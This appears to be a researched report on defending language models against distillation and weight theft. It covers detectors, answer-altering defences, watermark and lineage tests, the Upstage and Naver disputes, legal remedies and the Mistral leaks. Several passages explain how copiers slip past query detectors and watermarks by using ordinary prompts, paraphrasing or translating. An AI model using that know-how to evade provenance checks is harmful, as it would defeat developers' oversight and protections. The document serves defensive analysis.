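These results probably overstate how well the detector works. Much of the normal traffic came from a single task, such as judging film reviews, and a batch of Wikipedia text is easy to distinguish from film reviews. A general chatbot receives questions on many subjects. Liu and colleagues tried the same MMD detector in their October 2026 benchmark of copying methods, using batches of 50 queries, all from a copier.

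| Detector | SeqKD batches detected | QEDKS batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% |

SeqKD's prompts came from a fixed collection, 80 per cent of it taken from real people's conversations with chatbots, whereas QEDKS generates its own. MMD and SEAT therefore detected unusually written questions but missed a copier who asked what ordinary people ask. The benchmark is weak evidence on false alarms because it used only four normal batches. PRADA's false-alarm rate of 25 per cent, for example, means that it wrongly flagged one of the four.

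### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when copiers are rare. Suppose that 20 of a service's 20,000 accounts belong to copiers, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users:

copiers flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19

honest users flagged: 0.01 × 19,980 ≈ 200

The provider now has 219 suspicious accounts, and only about one in 11 belongs to a copier. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would add one copier to the list. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more, as the next table shows. Its second and third rows use the false-alarm rates of the MMD and Mahalanobis detectors, although the researchers measured those on batches of queries rather than accounts.

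| Detector | Copiers flagged | Honest users flagged | Copiers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 95% detection, 0.3% false alarms | 19 | 60 | 24% |
| 95% detection, 14.2% false alarms | 19 | 2,837 | 0.7% |
| First detector, then a second check | 17 | 10 | 63% |

The last row shows the result if the provider checks the 219 accounts again, using a test that flags 90 per cent of copiers and 5 per cent of honest users. This second check misses two copiers but clears 190 honest users. It must use different evidence from the first check, or it will repeat the same mistakes.

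The agencies suggest several kinds of evidence that don't depend on the content of queries. Help Net Security's summary lists accounts that run day and night without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost at once, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. A payment card shared by 40 supposedly unrelated companies would be stronger evidence than any of these. But eSecurity Planet notes that large automated jobs at ordinary businesses can produce some of the same signals. An insurance company that processes claims overnight might fail both checks, so the true figures would be worse than those in the last row.

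False alarms also build up over time. If the provider ran the first detector every week, and each week's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 1,900 honest users at least once over ten weeks. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review each case before the provider acts on it, and that customers have a clear way to appeal. Reviewers have to read some customers' queries, which reduces those customers' privacy.

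### Shifting the answers to mislead a student

Anti-distillation methods change a model's answers so that people can still use them but a student model trained on them learns less. The simplest methods in Jiang's *DistillGuard* experiments rewrote the answers or replaced some with wrong ones. Jiang divided each student's score by the score of a student trained on unaltered answers, so a result of 1 means the defence had no effect. Nine versions of the defences were each tested in three ways, and 26 of the 27 results lay between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception was the mathematics result for answers without working.

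Rewriting failed even at its heaviest setting, in which another model could freely rephrase and reorganise each answer as long as it stayed correct. The student then solved 69.4 per cent of the mathematics problems, slightly more than with the original answers. Replacing 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent. No provider could tell its customers that almost a third of its answers are deliberately wrong, and those answers would harm the customers far more than the copier. Jiang's copier asked each question only once and trained on every answer. A copier who discarded bad answers would presumably lose even less.

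More elaborate methods choose the changes by estimating their effect on a student. Diao and colleagues describe one that steers the model towards tokens likely to increase a student's errors on later tasks. This is antidistillation sampling, or ADS. The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it uses a substitute model to estimate the harm dᵢ that training on each possible token would do. In outline, it then adds a fraction λ of that harm to the token's ordinary score zᵢ:

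adjusted score = zᵢ + λ × dᵢ

Suppose two words would continue a solution equally well, with scores of 3.0 and 2.9, and the substitute model estimates their harms as 0 and 2. With λ at 0.1, the adjusted scores are 3.0 and 3.1, so the second word is now slightly more likely than the first. A reader would hardly notice one change, but the provider hopes that thousands will mislead a student. A larger λ should mislead the student more, but it also makes the model more likely to choose words with lower original scores.

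The October benchmark tested ADS, DOGe, which retrains a model's last layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting, in which a model rewrites each complete answer before the customer sees it. The copier sent 1,000 queries to the benchmark's Qwen teacher and trained its Qwen student on the answers. The figures are the student's average accuracy on the same six tests as before.

| Copying method | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
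|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Seven of the nine students trained on altered answers did worse than their counterparts and two did better. Only one difference was much larger than a point, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, so several of the others may be due to chance. ADS also made the QEDKS student resemble the teacher much less, reducing its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074, whereas DOGe increased it to 0.180. The copying method mattered more than the defence, since even with ADS the QEDKS student was more accurate than a SeqKD student trained on unaltered answers.

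The benchmark tested each defence at only one setting, and stronger settings might be more effective. It did not measure how the defences affected answers for honest users, so it cannot show whether the added protection of a stronger setting would justify any loss of quality in those answers. In both Jiang's experiments and the benchmark, teacher and student came from the same family of models, so results might differ for a student that has less in common with its teacher.

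### Sparing honest users

Diao and colleagues try to avoid giving honest users worse answers. Their method, Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), leaves the quality of each answer unchanged but makes answers to different accounts depend on one another. A model's answer x is determined by the query q and the random numbers ε used to choose among the likely tokens, so they write it as x = G(q, ε). Normally the software draws new random numbers for every request. LADS derives them from the subject of the query and the number of times that account has asked about the subject.

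For example, if two accounts each ask their third question about quadratic equations, the model uses the same random numbers to generate both answers. A person with one account never receives the same numbers twice for one subject, so their answers are as varied as usual. A copier who spreads similar questions over 100 accounts gets similar answers, which are less useful together.

Diao and colleagues prove how much is lost in a simplified case, in which the model produces text without any prompt and every account gets the same sequence of outputs. If a copier has K accounts and collects T outputs from each, the usual limit on the gap between the student's error in training and its error on new material shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under LADS it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With 100 accounts and 1,000 outputs from each:

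without LADS: 1/√100,000 ≈ 0.003

with LADS: 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032

The limit is ten times higher because the 100,000 outputs include only 1,000 different ones. Real copiers send prompts, and the loss then depends on how varied the task's questions are. A copier who needs answers about every branch of mathematics should lose less than one who asks for many variations on a few kinds of problem.

Diao and colleagues used a Qwen model with 397 billion weights to teach three student models with 7 or 8 billion. They report that LADS made the students less accurate in mathematics and programming. The October benchmark did not include LADS, so no like-for-like comparison with other defences is available. The claim that LADS is lossless holds only for people who use one account. Colleagues who each ask the model for ideas and then compare them may find the ideas unusually similar.

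Knowledge honeypots make a copier waste its query budget. Dai and Dong built collections of facts that are true but useless for the tasks a copier wants to learn, such as the ancient theory that four bodily fluids govern health. They kept a fact only if training a test model on it improved that model's results by no more than 0.02. Each collection has 1,500 topics, and the answer about each topic mentions three others. When the system detects possible copying, it adds a sentence about one of these topics to an otherwise normal answer. A copier who picks new questions from the subjects mentioned in earlier answers will then ask about one useless topic after another.

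In tests on medicine, finance and law, with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, honeypots reduced the agreement between student and teacher by 6.2 per cent on average. The effect was smaller on copiers who chose their questions in other ways. Dai and Dong found no loss of accuracy for honest users, but they represented those users with questions from standard tests, and their rule for suspecting people looks too broad for a real service:

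suspicion = 0.20 + 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens + 0.15 if it contains words such as "explain" or "define" + up to 0.35 that grows with the length of the session

The system acts when suspicion exceeds 0.6. Someone who asks long questions beginning with "explain" starts at 0.50 and, given a copier's budget of 1,000 queries, would pass 0.6 at about the 143rd question. A medical student revising for an exam could easily ask that many, and would then read about bodily fluids in an answer on blood pressure. This is a mild harm compared with a wrong answer, but it is confusing in a medical product.

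### The advice to alter answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions to US AI companies: detecting suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, sharing information about them with other companies, and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest varying the answers, limiting the depth of their reasoning, reaching correct conclusions by different routes or making the style inconsistent. A provider can also move suspected copiers to a less capable model without telling them.

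Experiments support some of this advice better than the rest. Limiting the reasoning shown resembles Jiang's removal of the working, which made a student model clearly worse at mathematics. Varying the style resembles the rewriting that had no effect. Moving a copier to a weaker model limits the abilities it can copy, but a student can sometimes learn as much from a weaker teacher. Z.AI gave up on Fable, which is one sign that spoiled answers can drive a copier away.

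The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs to make extraction harder. Help Net Security notes that stronger noise makes the model less accurate and less useful for everyone, and that providers can combine weaker noise with rate limits and monitoring.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that changes to a model's outputs are kept secret because a copier who knew about them would look for a way round them. But the agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers are much less likely to run these checks, so secrecy may hide the changes from them more effectively than from copiers.

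The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* raises the strongest objection, which is that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers without their knowledge. In the example with 20,000 accounts, a provider that followed the advice for everyone its detector flagged would secretly give worse answers to 19 copiers and 200 honest customers. Those customers might be using the answers to write software or check contracts, and they could not appeal a decision they did not know about. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether it applies to them.

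A provider can avoid most of this harm by responding openly to suspicion. It can slow the account down, ask for proof of identity or phone the customer, and an honest user can resolve any of these within days. Secret changes are easier to justify once separate evidence, such as false company documents, has confirmed that an account belongs to a copier. By then, however, the provider could close the account, so the remaining benefit of secret changes is that the copier wastes time and money before noticing. They are therefore most useful against large operators who would replace a closed account within minutes.

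Evaluators' work looks a lot like copying, because a safety institute or university may send thousands of similar questions in a short time, often from a template. If the provider secretly gave them a weaker model, they would publish scores that were too low, and a government might underestimate the full model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agencies say providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour.

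To do so, the provider has to know who they are. Registration would work for established institutes, but some evaluators deliberately use ordinary accounts to see what the public gets. A provider could at least record every answer it alters, so that it can later tell an evaluator or customer which results to discard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, also worries about discouraging legitimate uses of these models, including authorised distillation.

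### What a developer with few users can run

A small developer can apply most access controls without any traffic data. It can turn off token probabilities, require registration, set limits for each account and reserve detailed reasoning for verified customers. LADS also needs no history of normal traffic, although an engineer would have to modify the software that runs the model. ADS and DOGe require more work, such as setting up a substitute student or retraining the last layer, and the benchmark results do little to justify that extra work.

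A large copying campaign is easier to detect on a quiet service because it makes up more of the traffic. Suppose a national model receives 2,000 honest queries a day and a copier sends 150,000 queries over 30 days, or 5,000 a day. The copier would account for 71 per cent of the traffic during the campaign. If the same number of queries were spread over a year, the share would still be 17 per cent, and in the June tests the MMD detector caught almost all batches in which the copier's share was 10 per cent or more. On a service with ten million queries a day, the 30-day campaign would make up only 0.05 per cent. Low traffic helps only against copiers whose queries look different from normal ones, since the detector missed the SeqKD queries even when they filled the whole batch.

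The method needs little computing. The researchers processed 300 batches in under seven minutes. But a small service should wait for a large batch, because in tests on five of the 14 pairings, a batch of 1,500 queries with 5 per cent from a copier gave a 74.4 per cent chance of detection, while a batch of 100 gave only 1.2 per cent. A service that receives 2,000 queries a day collects 1,500 in about 18 hours, but one that receives 100 a day needs more than two weeks, by which time a copier with a narrow aim may have finished.

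The detector also needs a sample of normal traffic that contains no copying, which is harder to obtain. If copiers use a new API from its first week, their queries become part of what the detector treats as normal.

| Copying queries in the "normal" sample | False alarms | Detected at 5% copying queries | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
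| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When copying queries made up 5 per cent of the sample, the detector flagged most of the clean batches and missed nearly all the batches with the same share of copying queries. A developer can reduce this risk by building its first sample from the queries of people it knows, such as staff, pilot customers and partner universities, and by checking new material before adding it. The sample will still go out of date as customers change what they ask. The researchers did not test the detector in a range of languages, so a Korean or Swiss developer would have to check that the software recognises similar meanings in its users' languages.

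A developer with few users also has few false alarms. With 500 accounts and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about five honest customers, and an employee could telephone them all in a morning. Calling them is a better use of a small team's time than running a second, weaker model for suspects. It also suits a publicly funded developer, which would struggle to justify secretly giving worse answers to the citizens who paid for the model.

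A copier who needs only 1,000 answers and spreads the queries over a month would be much harder to find. Those queries would make up less than 2 per cent of the traffic on the service with 2,000 honest queries a day, well below the lowest share in the June tests. If the model has one valuable speciality, the developer's best protection against such a copier is to know who holds each account before the first query.

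## Proving that a model was copied

A developer whose defences fail may later notice a rival model that writes or reasons much like its own. Resemblance proves little by itself, because many models learn from the same public text and use similar designs. Researchers have developed two kinds of test. One looks for a provenance signal, a hidden statistical mark that a developer puts into its model's answers in the hope that any model trained on them will inherit it. The other, lineage verification, compares the answers of two finished models, or their weights if both sets are available, and doesn't require a mark to be added beforehand.

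### How a hidden mark becomes evidence

One common provenance signal is a watermark that favours certain tokens. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, and raises those tokens' scores. The selection changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader sees no obvious pattern. Someone with the key can reconstruct each selection and count how often a text uses a favoured token. Favoured tokens should make up about a quarter of unmarked text and a larger share of marked text.

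Let n be the number of tokens tested, k the number of favoured tokens among them, and γ the share expected by chance:

z = (k − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The result, the z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the number expected by chance. A student that has inherited only a faint mark might use favoured tokens 30 per cent of the time instead of 25.

| Tokens tested | Expected by chance | Counted | z | Chance of such a count in unmarked text |
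|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 30 | 1.2 | About 1 in 8 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 300 | 3.7 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 11.5 | Less than 1 in 10^30 |

The mark in the student's text is equally strong in every row, but ten times as much text makes z about three times as large. The teacher's owner can collect more text by sending the suspect model more queries, so even a faint mark should eventually be detectable.

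The formula assumes that every token is an independent trial. If a model keeps repeating a phrase, the same selections recur, so the tester counts the same evidence several times. A developer that checks many models can also flag some by chance. If unmarked text exceeds the threshold once in 1,000 tests, checking 2,000 unrelated models would produce about two false accusations.

### Three provenance methods in practice

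Liu and colleagues tested three provenance methods in their October 2026 benchmark. Radioactivity uses a watermark like the one above and favours a quarter of the vocabulary. ADFP also looks for favoured tokens but favours half of the vocabulary. GINSEW adds a regular wave to the model's token choices and searches the student's output for the same frequency.

The researchers trained students on 1,000 marked answers from the benchmark's Qwen teacher, and matching students on unmarked answers. The table shows each test's estimate of the probability that an unmarked model would score at least as high by chance. A low probability is evidence that the student inherited the mark.

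| Copying method | Radioactivity, unmarked answers | Radioactivity, marked answers | ADFP, unmarked answers | ADFP, marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| SODA | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |

ADFP found nothing. Radioactivity's result for QEDKS is poor evidence of copying, because the test detected a mark in a student that had never seen a marked answer and so could not have inherited one. That student's score should occur by chance about once in 38 million tests, and the student trained on marked answers scored almost the same. Both students had copied the teacher, so an accusation of copying would have been correct in either case, but a model that had never used the teacher's answers might produce a similar score. With SODA, the evidence of a mark was stronger in the student trained on unmarked answers.

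GINSEW's signal rose above its unmarked level for two of the three copying methods and fell to about a quarter of that level for the third, SODA. The increases mean little because all of GINSEW's signal-to-noise ratios were below 10^−19. None of the three marking methods changed a student's accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, as expected for marks meant only to identify a student. The benchmark did not test students trained on millions of answers, in which a mark might survive better.

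A copier can also rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried this on a separate set of SeqKD students, using the 2023 paraphrasing program DIPPER and machine translation into French and back. Each cell below gives the student's accuracy, then its fidelity to the teacher.

| Provenance method | Marked answers | Paraphrased first | Translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
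| ADFP | 60.3%, 0.325 | 56.7%, 0.140 | 48.9%, 0.035 |
| GINSEW | 56.3%, 0.376 | 56.2%, 0.167 | 51.1%, 0.047 |
| Radioactivity | 58.1%, 0.377 | 56.1%, 0.173 | 48.6%, 0.088 |

Radioactivity gave no evidence of a mark even without rewriting, when its probability was 0.31. The rise to 0.53 after paraphrasing and 0.80 after translation does not show successful evasion, because there was no usable signal to remove. ADFP's signal was zero throughout. GINSEW's signal was weaker in the marked student than in the unmarked one, and it rose after paraphrasing and fell after translation.

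The effect on quality is clearer. Translation lowered the students' accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points, and both kinds of rewriting reduced fidelity by more than half. A copier with better tools would probably lose less quality, since free rephrasing by a language model lowered the student's performance only slightly in Jiang's experiments.

### Comparing finished models

DuFFin, the benchmark's lineage test, measures how often the teacher and a suspect model choose the same option on the same multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues used 508 questions to compare three students of the Qwen teacher with four models not trained on its answers.

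| Model | Trained on the teacher's answers? | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 71% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 55% |
| QEDKS student | Yes | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 28% |
| SODA student | Yes | 25% |
| SeqKD student | Yes | 25% |

A useful test would give the three students the highest scores. When each student is paired with each of the other models, the student scores higher in only two of the 12 pairs, or 0.167, whereas guessing would average 0.5. Alibaba's own small chatbot scored highest. It was a demanding comparison because it shares a developer, and presumably much of its training data, with the teacher, but without it the students would still score higher in only two of nine pairs.

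All three students started as Qwen2.5-7B. After training, two of them agreed with the teacher slightly less than the original model did. Training on a thousand answers had evidently not changed which options they chose. An investigator would learn more by comparing a suspected copy with the model it started from, but the copier may not reveal which model that was.

Weights can provide much stronger evidence when someone has fine-tuned another developer's model, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the original pattern in the weights intact. They provide little evidence of distillation, because the student model has its own weights. If the copier offers only an API, the investigator cannot examine the weights.

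Even a genuine mark shows only that marked text reached the student. The student's developer may have bought transcripts without knowing their source, collected answers users had posted online, or trained on the output of another student of the same teacher. Someone could also forge a mark by generating marked text with a model that has learned it and slipping that text into a competitor's training data. The teacher's developer also needs account records to accuse a particular company of sending the queries.

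### The accusation against Upstage

South Korea had a public dispute over a model's lineage in January 2026, just before the first evaluation in its national model competition. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). If true, this would have broken the competition's requirement to train models from scratch.

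Ko's evidence was a similarity of 96.8 per cent in parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. LayerNorm weights are multipliers that keep the numbers passing through a network on a steady scale. Ko compared them using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

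cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists as vectors. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so almost any two models will score highly. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and the same formula gives −1, the lowest possible score. This version of the measure is the Pearson correlation.

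Sionic AI's own follow-up, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, made this correction. It added to the comparison INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, which Microsoft developed independently. The figures are for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair of models.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
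| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | About 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | About 0.02 |

By this measure, Solar Open was no closer to GLM-4.5-Air than Phi was. Sionic also compared each layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM-4.5-Air. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, layers in the same position should have been clearly more similar than the others.

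INTELLECT-3 is a useful comparison because fine-tuning had changed more than 90 per cent of the LayerNorm weights in its first three layers, and the pattern still matched. Sionic AI nevertheless concluded that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another. It recommended two broader tests: HuRef, which compares the directions of models' weights, and REEF, which compares their internal states. Its correction removed the evidence against Upstage but did not prove that Upstage had trained its model from scratch.

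Upstage supplied better evidence for that. DigitalToday reports that on 2 January its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government. About 2,000 more watched online. A model trained from random weights predicts text very badly at first and improves over weeks, whereas one fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air would have been fluent from the start. Faking a consistent series of logs and checkpoints would be much harder than changing a few multipliers.

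Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. LayerNorm weights make up about 0.0004 per cent of Solar Open, and Kim said this showed that the remaining 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models, but it shows only that Ko had not compared the rest. Kim also said that Solar Open shared about 80,000 tokens with the other model, or 41 per cent of Solar Open's 196,000-token vocabulary, whereas related vocabularies usually overlap by more than 70 per cent. The shared tokens are 53 per cent of the other model's vocabulary, which has roughly 150,000 tokens. Either figure suggests a separate vocabulary, but a company could build its own vocabulary and still copy weights, or borrow a vocabulary and train from scratch.

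Critics had also accused Upstage of reusing Zhipu's inference code, according to *Fairness dispute clouds national AI foundation model project*. Inference code runs a finished model and contains none of what the model learned. Upstage said it had used parts of a public codebase under the Apache 2.0 licence to make Solar Open easier to run, and it corrected the licence notice. Shared code can show that a licence was breached, but it is almost no evidence of where a model's weights came from.

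Ko apologised on 3 January for going public without checking the evidence more rigorously, DigitalToday reports. Upstage later advanced to the next round after ten outside specialists examined all the teams' technical reports and training logs.

### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoders

Naver Cloud's elimination on 15 January required no such investigation, because nobody disputed where the reused components of its model came from. The model used encoders, separate networks that turn images and sound into numbers the main language model can process. SemiAnalysis identifies them as Alibaba's Qwen encoders. Reusing a component with its trained weights is direct evidence of derivation, but only for that component, so it does not show that Naver copied its language model.

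The science ministry accepted that the encoders carried no licensing restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry objected that Naver had not trained them from newly initialised weights. Teams could use open-source tools and existing designs, but Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said they had to reset the weights completely and rebuild them with their own data.

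SemiAnalysis reports that the government had been unclear about what teams could borrow and settled this rule only after they had submitted their models. Naver did not score among the lowest and would otherwise have advanced. It accepted the decision and declined to reapply. In June it announced its own image encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026), so it was apparently able to build the missing component.

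An official at another start-up told Korea JoongAng Daily that the programme had come to look like "a contest of mutual accusations" (*Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Clear rules on borrowed parts, published before the work began, would have prevented much of this, but they would not have covered distillation. A company could start from random weights, write all its own code and train on millions of answers taken from another model without permission, and a check of weights and components would find nothing wrong.

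### What proof is worth in court

A developer that can show its model was copied still needs legal grounds to sue. Tiwari (2026) argues in *Learning or Extraction?* that contract law offers the most direct remedy in the United States. Major providers' terms forbid customers from training competing models on the answers they receive, so a provider can sue a customer who does this for breach of contract. Account records show who accepted the terms and what they asked. Showing that the customer trained on the answers is harder. A provenance signal could help show this, or at least persuade a court to order the disclosure of training records.

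Contracts generally bind only the people who agree to them. A company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the model developer's terms. An open-weight licence that forbids distillation has the same weakness, since someone who trains on a model's answers may never have downloaded the model. A developer that releases a model under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 has little reason to complain about copying.

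Private weights may qualify as a trade secret, but answers available to every customer are hard to call secret. Tiwari finds a possible argument for protecting them in *Compulife v. Newman*, a US case in which the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that using a bot to collect more than a person could manage by hand could be improper. A court might decide differently about a paying API customer, who has express permission to send queries, unlike those defendants. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also regards the trade secret status of extracted answers as unsettled.

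Copyright looks even less promising. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026. Tiwari concludes that the answers a copier collects have no protection. This may be less clear when a person has contributed substantially to an answer, but that person would usually be the customer who wrote the prompt, which would not help the developer.

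US computer-crime law prohibits unauthorised access, so it applies more clearly to someone who uses stolen keys or a false identity than to someone who uses a valid account for a forbidden purpose. Even a strong case may achieve little against someone abroad. Just Security warns that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce, and a civil judgment is worth little if the copier has no assets or customers within the court's reach.

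### H.R. 8283 and developers outside the United States

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would punish foreign copiers through sanctions instead of lawsuits. The version introduced on 15 April 2026 would require the government to identify foreign entities that extract closed American models and publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. The government would also have to consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. The president could also freeze their property in the United States.

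The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The bill tracker The Lobby (2026) lists the vote as 43 to 0 for an amended version. In November, Tiwari described both the bill and the BLADE Act, a Senate bill on distillation, as still in committee.

The bill as introduced would give a Korean or Swiss developer almost no protection. It defines the "owner" of a closed model as a US person, so if a Chinese company copied a closed Korean model, the model's developer could not seek help under the bill. American owners would not receive compensation either, because the bill creates no right to sue.

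The same developer could, however, be treated as an "entity of concern", which includes any foreign person who carries out or attempts an extraction attack on an American model, even in a friendly country. Breaking terms that forbid training on a model's answers counts as an attack, even without fake accounts or stolen keys. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries and from their timing relative to another model's development. Being placed on the Entity List could harm a national developer that relies on Nvidia chips far more than a lawsuit would.

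These provisions make the standard of evidence important. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) agrees that existing US law is probably inadequate but wants changes to protect legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article, reports proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing. Otherwise the list could depend on what AI companies choose to disclose about their competitors. The errors in the benchmark and the Upstage dispute are good reasons to publish these summaries.

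Foreign developers might benefit indirectly from two US bills, because anyone could read and use the guidance they would produce. H.R. 8283 would require a public report on detecting and preventing extraction. Another bill, introduced in October, would have the US standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

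A developer seeking a remedy would normally look first to its own country's law. South Korea's Unfair Competition Prevention Act restricts the unfair use of results that someone else achieved through substantial investment. Japan's act of the same name protects some collections of data that a company supplies only to selected customers. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive may be less helpful, because it generally allows people to study and test publicly available products. In India, companies have traditionally relied on contracts and duties of confidence. It is uncertain how courts would apply any of these rules to a model's answers, but a domestic court has the most power over a copier that sells its product in the developer's country.

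## Keeping the weight files from being stolen or leaked

A court cannot recall a weight file once strangers have downloaded it, though it can order a company to stop selling a copied model. France's Mistral faced this problem in January 2024. VentureBeat reports that on about 28 January a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's own models. According to The Decoder, it did at least as well in most early tests as Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model.

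Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had put the files online. The model was a retrained version of Meta's Llama 2, which Mistral had made so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked version was quantised, meaning that it stored each weight with fewer bits to save space. It also carried a watermark, though Mensch did not say what kind or whether it had helped to identify the employee.

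Once a customer held Mistral's file, its secrecy depended on everyone at that company with access to it, and it leaked without anyone having to break into Mistral. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not demand the file's removal. In the replies, collected in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user pointed out that people had already converted the files back to 16-bit weights several times. Conversion doesn't restore the lost precision, but it produces a version that others can train further.

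The leak probably did Mistral little harm, because the model was old and the company had made progress since. But if a shipyard's employee leaked a closed shipbuilding model, the developer would lose its whole advantage at once. Running a leaked file, or fine-tuning its safeguards away, requires only suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's design, which people may be able to infer from the weights.

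### Where the copies are

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, a public API, and machines that another organisation runs. The developer also has to protect backups and partners' copies.

| Copy | Why it exists | Who may be able to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The software saves checkpoints during the run | Engineers, administrators and, on a shared computer, other users |
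| Backups | Insurance against failures | Backup administrators and any outside storage company |
| Research copies | Fine-tuning and testing | Researchers, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Inference servers | Answering customers' queries | Operations staff, the hosting company and its suppliers |
| Customers' machines | Work on confidential documents | The customer's administrators and other staff |
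| Partners' machines | Joint development or outside evaluation | Staff at every partner |

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so guarding the main server achieves little if a researcher has left a less protected copy on another machine. RAND lists such forgotten copies as a separate attack path.

Some copies of the weights are hard to avoid because customers with confidential documents, such as the canton of Ticino, want to run the model on their own machines. Mistral AI still offers to install its models in a customer's own environment, as well as running them itself or through cloud partners. A developer that refused to hand over the weight file would lose some of this business, so it has to decide which customers it trusts with which models.

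### Intrusions since the miqu leak

Criminals broke into Mistral in May 2026. A worm had spread through hundreds of software packages that developers download and build into their own programs, and it affected a Mistral developer's computer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that a group called TeamPCP then offered to sell about 450 of the company's code repositories, totaling about 5 gigabytes, for about $25,000.

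Mistral confirmed that intruders had got into a code management system, but said they had reached only non-core repositories, not its research environments or hosted services. In September another seller advertised what they called Mistral's full source code. According to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026), Mistral found no evidence of a second intrusion, and at least four repository names matched the May list, so this may have been the same material. Neither seller is reported to have offered weights, but stolen code could still help an attacker plan a later attempt to steal them.

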